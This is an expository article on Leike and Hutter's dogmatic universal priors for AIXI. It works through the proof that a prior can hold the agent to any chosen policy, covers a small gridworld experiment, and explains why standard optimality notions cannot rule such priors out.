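# Dogmatic priors in universal agents: defect or source of caution

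## An agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act in an unknown environment. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The agent starts with a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each possible world is before it sees any evidence. It updates these weights as evidence arrives and always takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Its early behaviour therefore depends heavily on the prior, and in some cases all of its behaviour does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen rule of conduct, because the agent is nearly certain that breaking the rule would be punished forever. They treated this as a defect. But an agent that never leaves its routine also avoids the dangers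 of unfamiliar actions, which raises the question of whether such caution can rest on reasons or only on an arbitrary choice of weights.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The model belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, then receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a number that a supervisor types in. Each step has finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. The history is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far.

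A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. These probabilities can depend on the whole history. For example, a door might open only if the agent knocked on it a year earlier, or one wrong step might spoil everything afterwards. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes environments of the second kind by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) drops that assumption, which causes most of the trouble with priors.

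The set-up makes a large simplification by treating the agent as separate from its environment. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, as a chess program affects the board only through its moves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation and lets the agent predict its own actions as well, but it starts from the same cycle, with rewards again between 0 and 1.

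A sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, so the agent discounts: it multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a factor $\gamma_k$, where all the factors together have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the total discount still to come:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

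The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. Reward 1 forever has value 1 and reward 0 forever has value 0, regardless of the starting step. The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten steps of reward 1 followed by nothing are worth $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65, and rewards after the first 44 steps can change the value by less than 0.01. Information that increases reward only in the distant future is therefore worth little to a discounting agent.

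### Weighing one environment against another

If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate the best policy. It does not, so it spreads its belief over many environments by giving each a weight, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest observation and reward, then rescales the weights to restore their previous sum.

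Suppose there are only two candidate environments, and the agent has a single button to press. In the generous environment, a press yields reward 1 with probability 0.8, and otherwise 0. In the stingy environment, the probability is 0.2. If both start at weight 0.5, then after one rewarded press, multiplying each weight by the probability of that reward gives $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. Each further reward multiplies the odds in favour of the generous environment by four. The table gives the generous environment's weight after a run of rewarded presses, for an even prior and for a sceptical one.

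| Rewards in a row | Prior weight 50% | Prior weight 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 2 | 94% | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 39% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 72% |

If the generous environment is the true one, the sceptical agent started at odds of 99 to 1 against it and needed four rewards to favour it. At a million to one, it would have needed ten. The evidence needed to overcome a bad prior grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the odds, so the agent needs little of it, as long as evidence keeps arriving.

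The agent predicts and plans using the mixture, which is the weighted average of its candidate environments. With an even prior, the mixture gives the first press a 50% chance of reward. If that press is rewarded, the chance for the next press rises to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

### All computable environments at once

An agent meant for any world needs to consider more than two candidate environments. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can describe. More exactly, its class contains all lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below, though the program may never be able to tell how close it is. Leike thinks it is a weak assumption that the true environment belongs to so large a class, since current physical theories are computable.

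A universal prior gives each environment $\nu$ in this class a weight $w_\nu$ greater than zero, with a total of at most 1. The standard recipe is

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. An environment with a 10-bit program gets weight 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one millionth. Simple worlds thus count for more, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but no describable world gets a weight of zero, so evidence can in principle rescue any of them. The universal mixture, written $\xi$, is the weighted average over the whole class:

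$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu .$$

How long a program must be depends on the machine that runs it, so the recipe needs a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. There are infinitely many such machines, and a world that takes a long program on one may take a very short one on another, much as a task may need pages of code in one programming language and a single built-in command in another. The choice of machine therefore determines how much weight each world gets.

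AIXI is a policy that is optimal in the universal mixture: after every history it takes an action that maximises expected discounted reward under $\xi$. (Where two actions tie, either will do.) The value of a policy in the mixture is an average of its values in the separate environments,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

where $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the weight of $\nu$ after Bayes' rule has taken account of the history $h$. This equation shows how a prior gets into conduct. If a heavily weighted environment makes some action disastrous, the disaster enters the average with that heavy weight, and the agent will avoid the action even though it has never seen it do any harm.

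No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object or compute AIXI's policy. Leike recommends reading AIXI as an abstract description of a very capable learner rather than as a plan for building one.

### Why a predictor can shrug off the choice of machine

The same prior was first used for a simpler task, pure prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and guesses each bit before it appears. If some program $p$ generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most about $1.4$ errors per bit of $p$ over the entire infinite sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 1,400 errors.

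A new reference machine can imitate the old one using a translating program of fixed length, say 500 bits. Any program for the old machine runs on the new one with this translator in front of it, so no shortest program grows by more than 500 bits. This is the invariance theorem. In the example, the ceiling on errors rises from about 1,400 to about 2,100, however long the sequence runs. The translator could be enormous, and Leike grants that the theorem gives no guarantee for any given finite time that holds for all machines. But even a terrible choice of machine raises the ceiling by only a finite amount.

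Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that no invariance theorem was known for agents that act, and in their introduction they said that none can exist for AIXI. Predictors and agents differ in the evidence they receive. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can learn from every mistake. Meulemans and colleagues cite the general form of this result, which is that the total prediction loss of a Bayesian mixture has an upper bound proportional to $\log(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The sceptic in the table had a loss of this kind. An agent, though, sees only what follows the actions it takes. If a distorted prior stops it from ever taking some action, it never gets the observations that would correct the prior, and its loss can grow without limit.

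### Learning about the arm one pulls

What survives for an agent is on-policy convergence: its predictions about the policy it follows become correct. If the true environment $\mu$ has positive weight and the agent follows the policy $\pi$, then with probability 1

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h) \to 0$$

as the history $h$ grows. This holds for every policy, AIXI's own included, and it does not require the environment to be regular or forgiving. It makes no promise about the value of actions that the agent never takes.

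The simplest example of the gap is a bandit problem, in which the agent picks one of several slot-machine arms at each step and the chance of a reward depends only on the arm. Suppose the red arm gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls, and the agent has pulled it for so long that its estimate of this rate is very close to 0.6. The blue arm gives either 0.9 on every pull or nothing on every pull, so one pull would reveal which. The agent assigns weight $w$ to the good case, and red's rewards carry no information about blue.

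With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on red forever has value 0.6. Suppose that the agent tries blue once and then keeps to the better arm. In the good case it collects 0.9 from then on. In the bad case it loses one step and returns to red, for a value of $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. The trial is therefore worth

$$0.9\,w + 0.54\,(1-w) = 0.54 + 0.36\,w,$$

which exceeds 0.6 only if $w$ is above one sixth. An agent with $w = 0.2$ tries blue, and if the good case is true it earns 0.9 per step ever after. An agent with $w = 0.1$ never tries it. Since both hypotheses about blue agree on what red does, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number at every pull, and $w$ is still 0.1 after a million of them. If blue was in fact the good arm, the agent gives up 0.3 per step forever, while its predictions about red are as accurate as anyone could ask. By its own weights it has made no mistake.

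Trying blue here is exploration, which means taking an action for what it may reveal and giving up reward the agent could expect to collect now. Exploitation means using what the agent already knows to collect reward. AIXI has no separate mechanism for exploration. It explores exactly when the expected gain from learning more exceeds the expected loss of reward, and both expectations depend on its prior.

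In this bandit a failed experiment wastes one step, but in other environments it can forfeit all future reward. Leike contrasts video games, where a player who loses starts again, with a robot that drives off a cliff and has no chance to learn from the experience. A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which the attainable reward is low. Suppose that in the bad case blue jams the whole machine, so that neither arm ever gives a reward again. Trying blue is then worth only $0.9\,w$, so $w$ must exceed two thirds for the trial to be worthwhile, up from one sixth. An agent that thinks the two cases equally likely would try blue if the arm were at worst a dud (0.72 against 0.6), but not if it might be a trap (0.45 against 0.6). Pulling red, however many times, gives the agent no evidence about whether the trap exists.

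## How a dogmatic prior makes an agent follow any chosen policy

In the bandit with the jamming arm, the agent stayed on red because it gave enough weight to one bad hypothesis about one action. Leike and Hutter extended this to every action at once. A computable policy $\pi$ is any rule for acting that a program can carry out, such as always pulling red. For any such policy, they showed how to set the weights of a universal prior so that the agent expects every departure from $\pi$ to lead to hell, their word for reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Nothing the agent sees while it follows $\pi$ counts against this belief. They called the prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to any arbitrary "dogmatic ideology". Ten years later, Meulemans and colleagues still used it as their example of a bad universal prior.

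The result is Theorem 7 of their paper. Take any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any number $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is a second universal mixture $\xi'$ with the following property. Suppose that the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout the history $h$, and that under $\xi$ it is worth more than $\varepsilon$ to go on following it:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon .$$

Then the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$. The proof builds $\xi'$ explicitly and is short enough to go through in full.

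### An environment that copies the mixture

The main ingredient is a single environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives exactly the same probabilities as the original mixture $\xi$. At the first action that differs from the one $\pi$ prescribes, $\nu$ returns observation 0 and reward 0, and it returns the same pair at every later step. For a history $h$ and a next action $a$,

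$$\nu(o, r \mid h, a) = \begin{cases} \xi(o, r \mid h, a) & \text{if every action up to and including } a \text{ agrees with } \pi,\\ 1 & \text{if some action disagreed with } \pi \text{ and } (o,r) = (0,0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

There is no way back. An agent that departs once and then returns to $\pi$ still gets nothing.

A universal prior can give this environment weight only if the environment is lower semicomputable. It is, because a program can approximate $\xi$ from below and, since $\pi$ is computable, compare each action with the one $\pi$ would have taken. The theorem requires $\pi$ to be computable only for this comparison.

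It matters that $\nu$ copies the mixture $\xi$ rather than one particular world. If $\nu$ copied a world that pays an obedient agent reward 1 at every step, a single reward of 0 would refute $\nu$, along with its prediction of hell for disobedience. A copy of $\xi$ cannot fail in this way, because $\xi$ adapts to whatever the agent observes and $\nu$ adapts with it. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ predicts its observations and rewards exactly as well as $\xi$ does.

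### Why the new prior is still universal

The dogmatic mixture puts a weight of one half on $\nu$ and a small weight on the original mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

An environment that had weight $w$ under the old prior now has weight at least $\varepsilon w/2$, which is still positive, as a universal prior requires. The weights sum to at most $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$, which is below the limit of 1 whenever $\varepsilon < 1$. Larger $\varepsilon$ can be ignored because values lie between 0 and 1, which makes the theorem trivial for $\varepsilon \geq 1$. The construction also requires $\varepsilon$ to be computable. If it is not, a slightly smaller computable number can replace it.

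With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each ordinary environment keeps one two-hundredth of its old weight. The weight of a world with a 10-bit program drops from 1/1,024 to 1/204,800. For a pure predictor, this 200-fold cut has the same effect as adding about 7.6 bits to the program. At 1.4 errors per bit, that raises the upper bound on wrong guesses by about 11 over the entire infinite sequence, which is modest by the standard that makes universal priors attractive for prediction. The definition of a universal prior also allows the change, since it sets no minimum size for any weight.

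### Why the agent never departs

Consider a history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout. The environment $\nu$ and the mixture $\xi$ gave the same probability to everything that happened in it, so Bayes' rule has multiplied their weights by the same number. Their ratio is what it was at the start, $\frac{1}{2}$ to $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$. After rescaling to a sum of 1, the two weights are

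$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } \nu \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } \xi .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two probabilities are 99.01% and 0.99%, or odds of 100 to 1. The agent that started at 99 to 1 against the generous button needed only four rewards to change its mind. Here the starting odds are almost the same, but they are still 100 to 1 after a million steps, because every observation was equally probable under both hypotheses.

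The agent now has to choose its next action. Write $\alpha$ for the action that $\pi$ prescribes and $\beta$ for any other. The value of a policy in $\xi'$ is the weighted average of its values in $\nu$ and in $\xi$. Take $\alpha$ first, and suppose the agent continues with $\pi$ afterwards. The two parts agree about this course of action, so averaging them changes nothing:

$$V_{\xi'}^{\pi}(h\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,V_\xi^\pi(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,V_\xi^\pi(h) = V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon .$$

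(Here $h\alpha$ is the history $h$ followed by the action $\alpha$.) The best plan that starts with $\alpha$ is worth at least this much. Now take $\beta$. In $\nu$ it leads to hell, which has value 0. In $\xi$ it may lead to something good, but no value is above 1. So even the best plan that starts with $\beta$ satisfies

$$V_{\xi'}^{*}(h\beta) \le \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon .$$

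Every plan that starts with $\beta$ is worth less than $\varepsilon$, and at least one plan that starts with $\alpha$ is worth more. So $\alpha$ is the only optimal action, and the agent takes it whatever its rule for breaking ties. The same argument applies at each later step for as long as the value of $\pi$ stays above $\varepsilon$.

### A policy worth 0.3

Leike and Hutter illustrate the theorem with a guessing game. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and gets reward 1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that the sequence consists entirely of 1s and that $\pi$ is the rule "guess 1, then 0, then 0, and repeat". The rule is right on every third guess. With $\gamma = 0.9$, once the agent has learned the pattern, the value of going on with $\pi$ is lowest just after a correct guess, when two failures come next. It is then

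$$(1-0.9)\cdot\frac{0.9^2}{1-0.9^3} \approx 0.30 .$$

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth 0.30 under both the dogmatic mixture and the original one. Suppose the obvious improvement, guessing 1 at every step, is worth 0.95 under the original mixture. An agent with the original prior would switch at once. For the dogmatic agent, the switch is worth only $0.0099 \times 0.95$, or about 0.009. Even if perfect reward forever after the switch were certain under $\xi$, the dogmatic agent would value switching at less than 0.01, about one thirtieth of what it expects from continuing with $\pi$.

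So the agent gets a third of the bits right, while coin flips would get half. It has enough information about the sequence to do better. By on-policy convergence, its predictions about its own rewards become correct, so it comes to expect no reward for the second and third guesses in each round. It makes them anyway because it gives 99% weight to the possibility that the other guess, which would earn a reward in the true environment, leads to hell.

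A weight on hell well below 99% can be enough for this. A policy worth 0.3 exceeds $\varepsilon = 0.29$, which gives $\nu$ a weight of $1/1.29$, or about 78%, along the policy. The required weight falls as the policy's value rises. If a policy is worth 0.6, like the red arm, no rival can beat it once hell has somewhat more than 40% of the weight, because the rival is then worth at most the remaining weight. Keeping an agent on a low-value policy requires a very small $\varepsilon$.

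The condition $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$ concerns the value the agent expects from the policy under the original mixture, given its history. The policy's true value affects this expectation only through the rewards the agent has seen. If the expected value falls to $\varepsilon$ or below, the agent is no longer guaranteed to follow the policy, and it may deviate because it expects to lose little by doing so.

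The same construction works in more familiar reinforcement learning settings. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to any arm with a positive expected reward, including the worst such arm. If the agent can move between states, the prior can hold AIXI in any loop that yields some reward. The agent with the jamming arm was guarding against a specific danger, but a dogmatic agent avoids the blue arm only because $\pi$ happens to be "pull red". With a different $\pi$, it would have avoided red just as strongly.

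### From single actions to a whole life

Theorem 7 covers one action at a time and carries a condition. Leike and Hutter removed the condition by making $\varepsilon$ small enough, which gives Corollary 8: for every computable policy $\pi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that an agent that is optimal under $\xi'$ has almost the same value as $\pi$ in every environment $\mu$,

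$$\left|V_\mu^{\pi^*_{\xi'}} - V_\mu^\pi\right| < \varepsilon .$$

Here $\pi^*_{\xi'}$ is the AIXI policy for the mixture $\xi'$, and both values include rewards from the agent's first step onward. The same mixture works for every environment, including those that no program can describe.

The proof relies on discounting, which gives distant rewards little weight. If two policies act alike for the first $k$ steps, their values can differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$, the share of the total discount that lies beyond step $k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, following $\pi$ for 44 steps is therefore enough to bring AIXI's value within 0.01 of $\pi$'s, whatever AIXI does afterwards.

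We still need to ensure that the agent follows $\pi$ for those 44 steps, however low the rewards. There are only finitely many histories of that length. If each step can produce four combinations of observation and reward, then $4^{44}$ of them, about $3 \times 10^{26}$, agree with $\pi$. After each of these histories, the value of continuing with $\pi$ under $\xi$ is positive, because the class contains an environment with positive weight that produces exactly that history and then gives reward 1 forever. Since there are finitely many of these values, they have a positive minimum. If we build the dogmatic prior with a new threshold $\varepsilon'$ below that minimum, the condition of Theorem 7 holds after every one of these histories, so the agent keeps following $\pi$ even after 43 rewards of 0 in a row.

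This requires a more extreme prior. The odds in favour of $\nu$ are 1 to $\varepsilon'$, and $\varepsilon'$ may have to be tiny if the original mixture gives little chance of recovery after a long run of failures. Corollary 8 guarantees that the agent follows $\pi$ only up to step $k$. After that, the theorem may still imply that the agent follows $\pi$ if the policy earns enough reward, but the corollary does not rely on this.

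The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning that the discount factors are all zero after step $m$ and the agent does not care what happens later. By Corollary 9, for any policy there is a universal mixture under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones in every history that agrees with the policy during the lifetime. The policy need not even be computable. Only finitely many histories fit into $m$ steps, so a program can store the policy's action for each of them in a table, which $\nu$ can use to check the agent's actions.

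Leike and Hutter titled this corollary "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI". It means that no one could prove from a complete record of an agent's conduct over its finite lifetime that the agent was not AIXI, because some universal prior would make that conduct optimal. They used the infinite-lifetime version to show that a well-known measure of machine intelligence also depends on the choice of prior.

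### A punishing twin for every environment

The construction so far requires the mixture $\xi$ over the class of lower semicomputable environments to belong to that class, because $\nu$ copies $\xi$ and must belong to it too. Smaller classes often lack this property. For example, if the class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can compute to any desired accuracy, the mixture over all of them is not such an environment. Similarly, if an engineer writes down fifty possible maps of a building, the average of the maps is usually not one of the fifty.

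Leike adapted the proof to such classes in his thesis, as Theorem 5.5. In place of one environment that copies the mixture, he gave each environment $\nu$ in the class a twin $\rho_\nu$. The twin behaves just like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and sends it to hell at the first departure. He then moved most of the weight of each environment to its twin. In the new mixture,

$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\rho_\nu ,$$

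so $\rho$ is the average of the twins with the old weights. (If some twin was already in the class with a weight of its own, it keeps $\varepsilon$ times that weight in addition.) The new weights add up to 1 whenever the old ones did, and each is still positive.

A twin makes the same predictions as its original while the agent follows $\pi$, so Bayes' rule always changes their weights by the same factor. The generous and stingy buttons illustrate what the agent can and cannot learn as a result. Suppose $\pi$ is "press the button at every step", so that leaving the button alone is the departure. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an even split between generous and stingy, the weights change as follows over a run of rewarded presses.

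| Rewards in a row | Generous | Stingy | Generous, hell if it stops | Stingy, hell if it stops | Total for hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 79.2% | 19.8% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.996% | 0.004% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 99% |

The agent quickly learns which kind of button it has. Four rewards take it from complete uncertainty to 99.6% confidence that the button is the generous kind, as they did for the undogmatic agent with an even prior. But those rewards don't change its belief about what would happen if it stopped pressing.

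The rest of the argument goes much as before. Following $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ in both parts of the mixture, and therefore overall. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing in the part with weight $1-\varepsilon$ and at most 1 in the part with weight $\varepsilon$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon$ in total. For the policy worth 0.3, following it is again worth 0.3 and departing from it at most 0.01. Leike derived the two corollaries from this version as well.

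A dogmatic prior requires a class that contains, for each relevant environment, a twin in which departing from the chosen policy leads to a hell. Leike and Hutter identified an important class where this danger does not arise, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead as it gets older. In this class, the ergodic Markov decision processes, the next outcome depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state it has left. Every mistake is therefore recoverable, so no environment in the class contains a hell and a prior over the class cannot be dogmatic in this way. A Bayesian agent with such a growing horizon eventually acts optimally in these environments, whatever its prior.

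### A prior under which all actions are equal

Leike and Hutter constructed a second bad prior, the indifference prior (Theorem 6), for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, their altered reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each step. If the bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the rest of the program unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine swaps it for the other action first. All keys have the same weight, so even an agent that learns the bits for past steps can't predict whether its next action will be swapped. Its actions therefore make no difference to what it expects to observe during its lifetime, every policy is optimal, and its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. A dogmatic prior has the opposite effect, since it leaves the agent exactly one acceptable action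 and needs a new mixture for each policy. It also works for an unlimited lifetime, whereas the indifference prior works only for the $m$ steps built into the machine. An agent that cares about later steps will again prefer some actions to others.

### A simulated agent that stays in its corner

The theorem concerns an agent that no computer can run. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tried the idea on approximations of AIXI that are small enough to run in a web browser. Each agent starts in the top left corner of a grid of tiles, $10 \times 10$ in the standard set-up. At each step it can move to a neighbouring tile or stand still, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. An empty tile lets it pass with a small penalty. A dispenser gives a reward of 100 with some fixed probability, 0.75 in the standard set-up. A trap tile penalises the agent at every step for the rest of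 the run, and it looks like an empty tile until the agent steps on it.

The agent's planner is also much weaker than AIXI's. It looks six steps ahead and simulates a limited number of possible futures, 600 per decision under the thesis's standard settings. A standard run lasts 200 steps.

In the dogmatic prior experiment, Aslanides gave the agent a set of candidate environments, weighted so that the tiles next to it had a high probability, though below 1, of being traps. The true environment had no traps. The agent expected to lose 5 per step forever if it fell into a trap, and 1 per step if it waited. It stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never collected a positive reward. The thesis has no reward curve for this run because Aslanides didn't find the result interesting enough to plot.

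The agent's choice follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives the traps a probability of 99%, and that the one safe possibility is as attractive as it could be, with a dispenser on the very next tile. Over six steps, leaving the slight discount aside, waiting costs 6. A trap costs 30, and the dispenser brings in about 450. Moving is then worth

$$0.99 \times (-30) + 0.01 \times 450 = -25.2 ,$$

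which is far worse than −6. With these figures the agent would need to put the probability of a trap below about 95% before it took the step, and that is with a dispenser next door. If the nearest dispenser is more than six steps away, the planner cannot see it at all, and any risk of a trap is enough to keep the agent where it is.

The prior causes this outcome, although the short look-ahead makes it easier to produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a constant reward of −5 has value 0 and a constant reward of 100 has value 1, waiting has value $4/105$, or about 0.04. If traps have 99% of the weight, moving has value at most 0.01, however far ahead the agent can plan. Waiting in a corner for 200 steps meets the condition of the theorem even though it earns a negative reward, while an agent on a standard dispenser would average about 75 per step.

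The experiment also reproduces the part of the construction that blocks learning. While the agent stands still, it sees the same walls whether or not the neighbouring tiles are traps, so its weights do not change. A single step onto a neighbouring tile would have revealed whether that tile was a trap. The run adds little as a test of the theory, since the result was predictable from the settings, and Aslanides does not report how the behaviour changes as the probability of a trap falls. It does show that the effect needs neither infinite computing power nor a prior over all computable worlds, since it occurs with a handful of hypotheses about a small maze.

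The same kind of agent behaves differently with another prior. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran a Bayesian agent on similar grids with equal weights on every possible location of the dispenser, and did not include a dogmatic prior. That agent kept moving through the maze because each empty tile it crossed raised the probability that the dispenser was on one of the unvisited tiles. It left the corner only because its prior gave weight to a reward somewhere else.

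## By which standards the dogmatic prior is bad

In a world without hell, a dogmatic agent gives up reward for as long as it exists. In the guessing game, where every bit is a 1 and the agent's rule is "1, then 0, then 0", it misses about 667,000 rewards in the first million guesses. The shortfall keeps growing at the same rate because following the rule never lowers the weight the agent puts on hell. Yet a single reward for a guess that broke the rule would be enough to correct the agent. It would cut the weight on hell from 99% to 0, because hell gives probability 0 to any reward after a departure from the rule.

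Leike and Hutter blamed the combination of discounting and a prior. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward early, while it still relies heavily on its prior. But they noted that AIXI succeeds at the guessing game if it cares only about the next reward. On two steps out of three, the agent expects its rule to fail, so following the rule has an expected reward of almost nothing. The other guess has an expected reward of about 0.01, because the agent sees a small chance that there is no hell. The agent therefore breaks the rule, gets its reward and learns that there is no hell. An agent that looks further ahead would risk the later rewards that the rule still earns.

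This is a strong case against the prior, but the agent has made no mistake when judged by the prior's own weights, so calling the prior bad requires a standard from outside it.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy's score is its value from the first step onward, averaged over all environments in the class with the weights of a universal prior:

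$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi .$$

Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains both hell and its opposite, heaven, which gives reward 1 forever. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same mixture $\xi$ as the agent, so it is optimal on average under that particular prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of this measure "by definition", and adds that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment.

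Leike and Hutter asked what happens if the agent and the measure use different priors. Their Corollary 13, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", fixes the measure and changes the agent. For every universal mixture $\xi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a mixture $\xi'$ such that

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi^*_{\xi'}) < \inf_\pi \Upsilon_\xi(\pi) + \varepsilon .$$

The agent with the lowest score minimises expected reward under $\xi$. No program can compute its whole policy, but a program can store its first $k$ actions in a table. Because later rewards are discounted, a large enough $k$ brings the program's score within $\varepsilon/2$ of the lowest. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow the table closely enough to score within $\varepsilon/2$ of the program. The resulting AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, yet its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible.

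Corollary 14 leaves the agent unchanged but changes the measure so that the agent scores badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button. The new measure puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on an environment in which pressing left first leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99, even if it acts at random from then on.

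By Corollary 15, any computable policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest score under some universal mixture. "Do nothing" is a computable policy, so it is almost the most intelligent way to behave under a universal prior called the dogmatic prior for that policy. AIXI has the top score under this prior, and it too does nothing until the remaining rewards hardly count. The dogmatic prior leaves the score of doing nothing unchanged and lowers the scores of the best alternatives. For example, if doing nothing scored 0.3 under the original mixture and the best alternative scored 0.8, doing nothing would still score 0.3 under the dogmatic prior, but the best alternative would score barely more than 0.3.

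Legg-Hutter intelligence therefore counts against the dogmatic prior only if we already trust some reference prior. Leike and Hutter suggested that the search for a natural universal machine should treat the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, but they knew of no successful definition of "natural". One could require short programs that translate between a candidate machine and a reference machine in both directions. The dogmatic machine needs only a few extra bits to run the original machine's programs, so it easily meets the requirement in that direction. In the other direction, the translator must contain a description of the policy $\pi$, which excludes complicated dogmas but adds very little length for a rule as short as "do nothing". Someone must also choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid that choice by deriving the weights of all machines from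 how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no stable set of weights exists.

### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality compares policies environment by environment, so it needs no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, and for some years this seemed to be a guarantee that didn't depend on the reference machine.

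Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine because every policy is Pareto optimal, as Leike and Hutter showed in Theorem 18. For example, a policy that guesses 1, then 0, then 0 does worse than always guessing 1 if the sequence consists of 1s. But it does better in another environment in the class, which rewards a first guess of 1 and then sends the agent to heaven if its second guess is 0 and to hell if it is 1. Always guessing 1 therefore does not dominate this policy.

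The general proof works the same way. Suppose a rival policy dominates $\pi$. The two must act differently after some finite history, since otherwise they would get the same reward in every environment. One environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". A program can always describe it, even if no program can compute $\pi$, because the program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

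So Pareto optimality can't be used against the dogmatic prior, or against anything else. Even an agent that tries to earn no reward is Pareto optimal. The buddy environments resemble the worlds that a dogmatic agent believes in, where every action except the chosen one leads to hell. A dogmatic prior has to give such worlds most of the weight, but Pareto optimality only requires that they exist.

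### Asymptotic optimality

We cannot require an agent to do well in every environment from the start. Suppose that in one world the left button leads to heaven and the right button to hell, and that in another world the reverse is true. Whichever button an agent presses first, it loses everything in one of the two worlds. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent eventually makes the best of whatever situation it is in.

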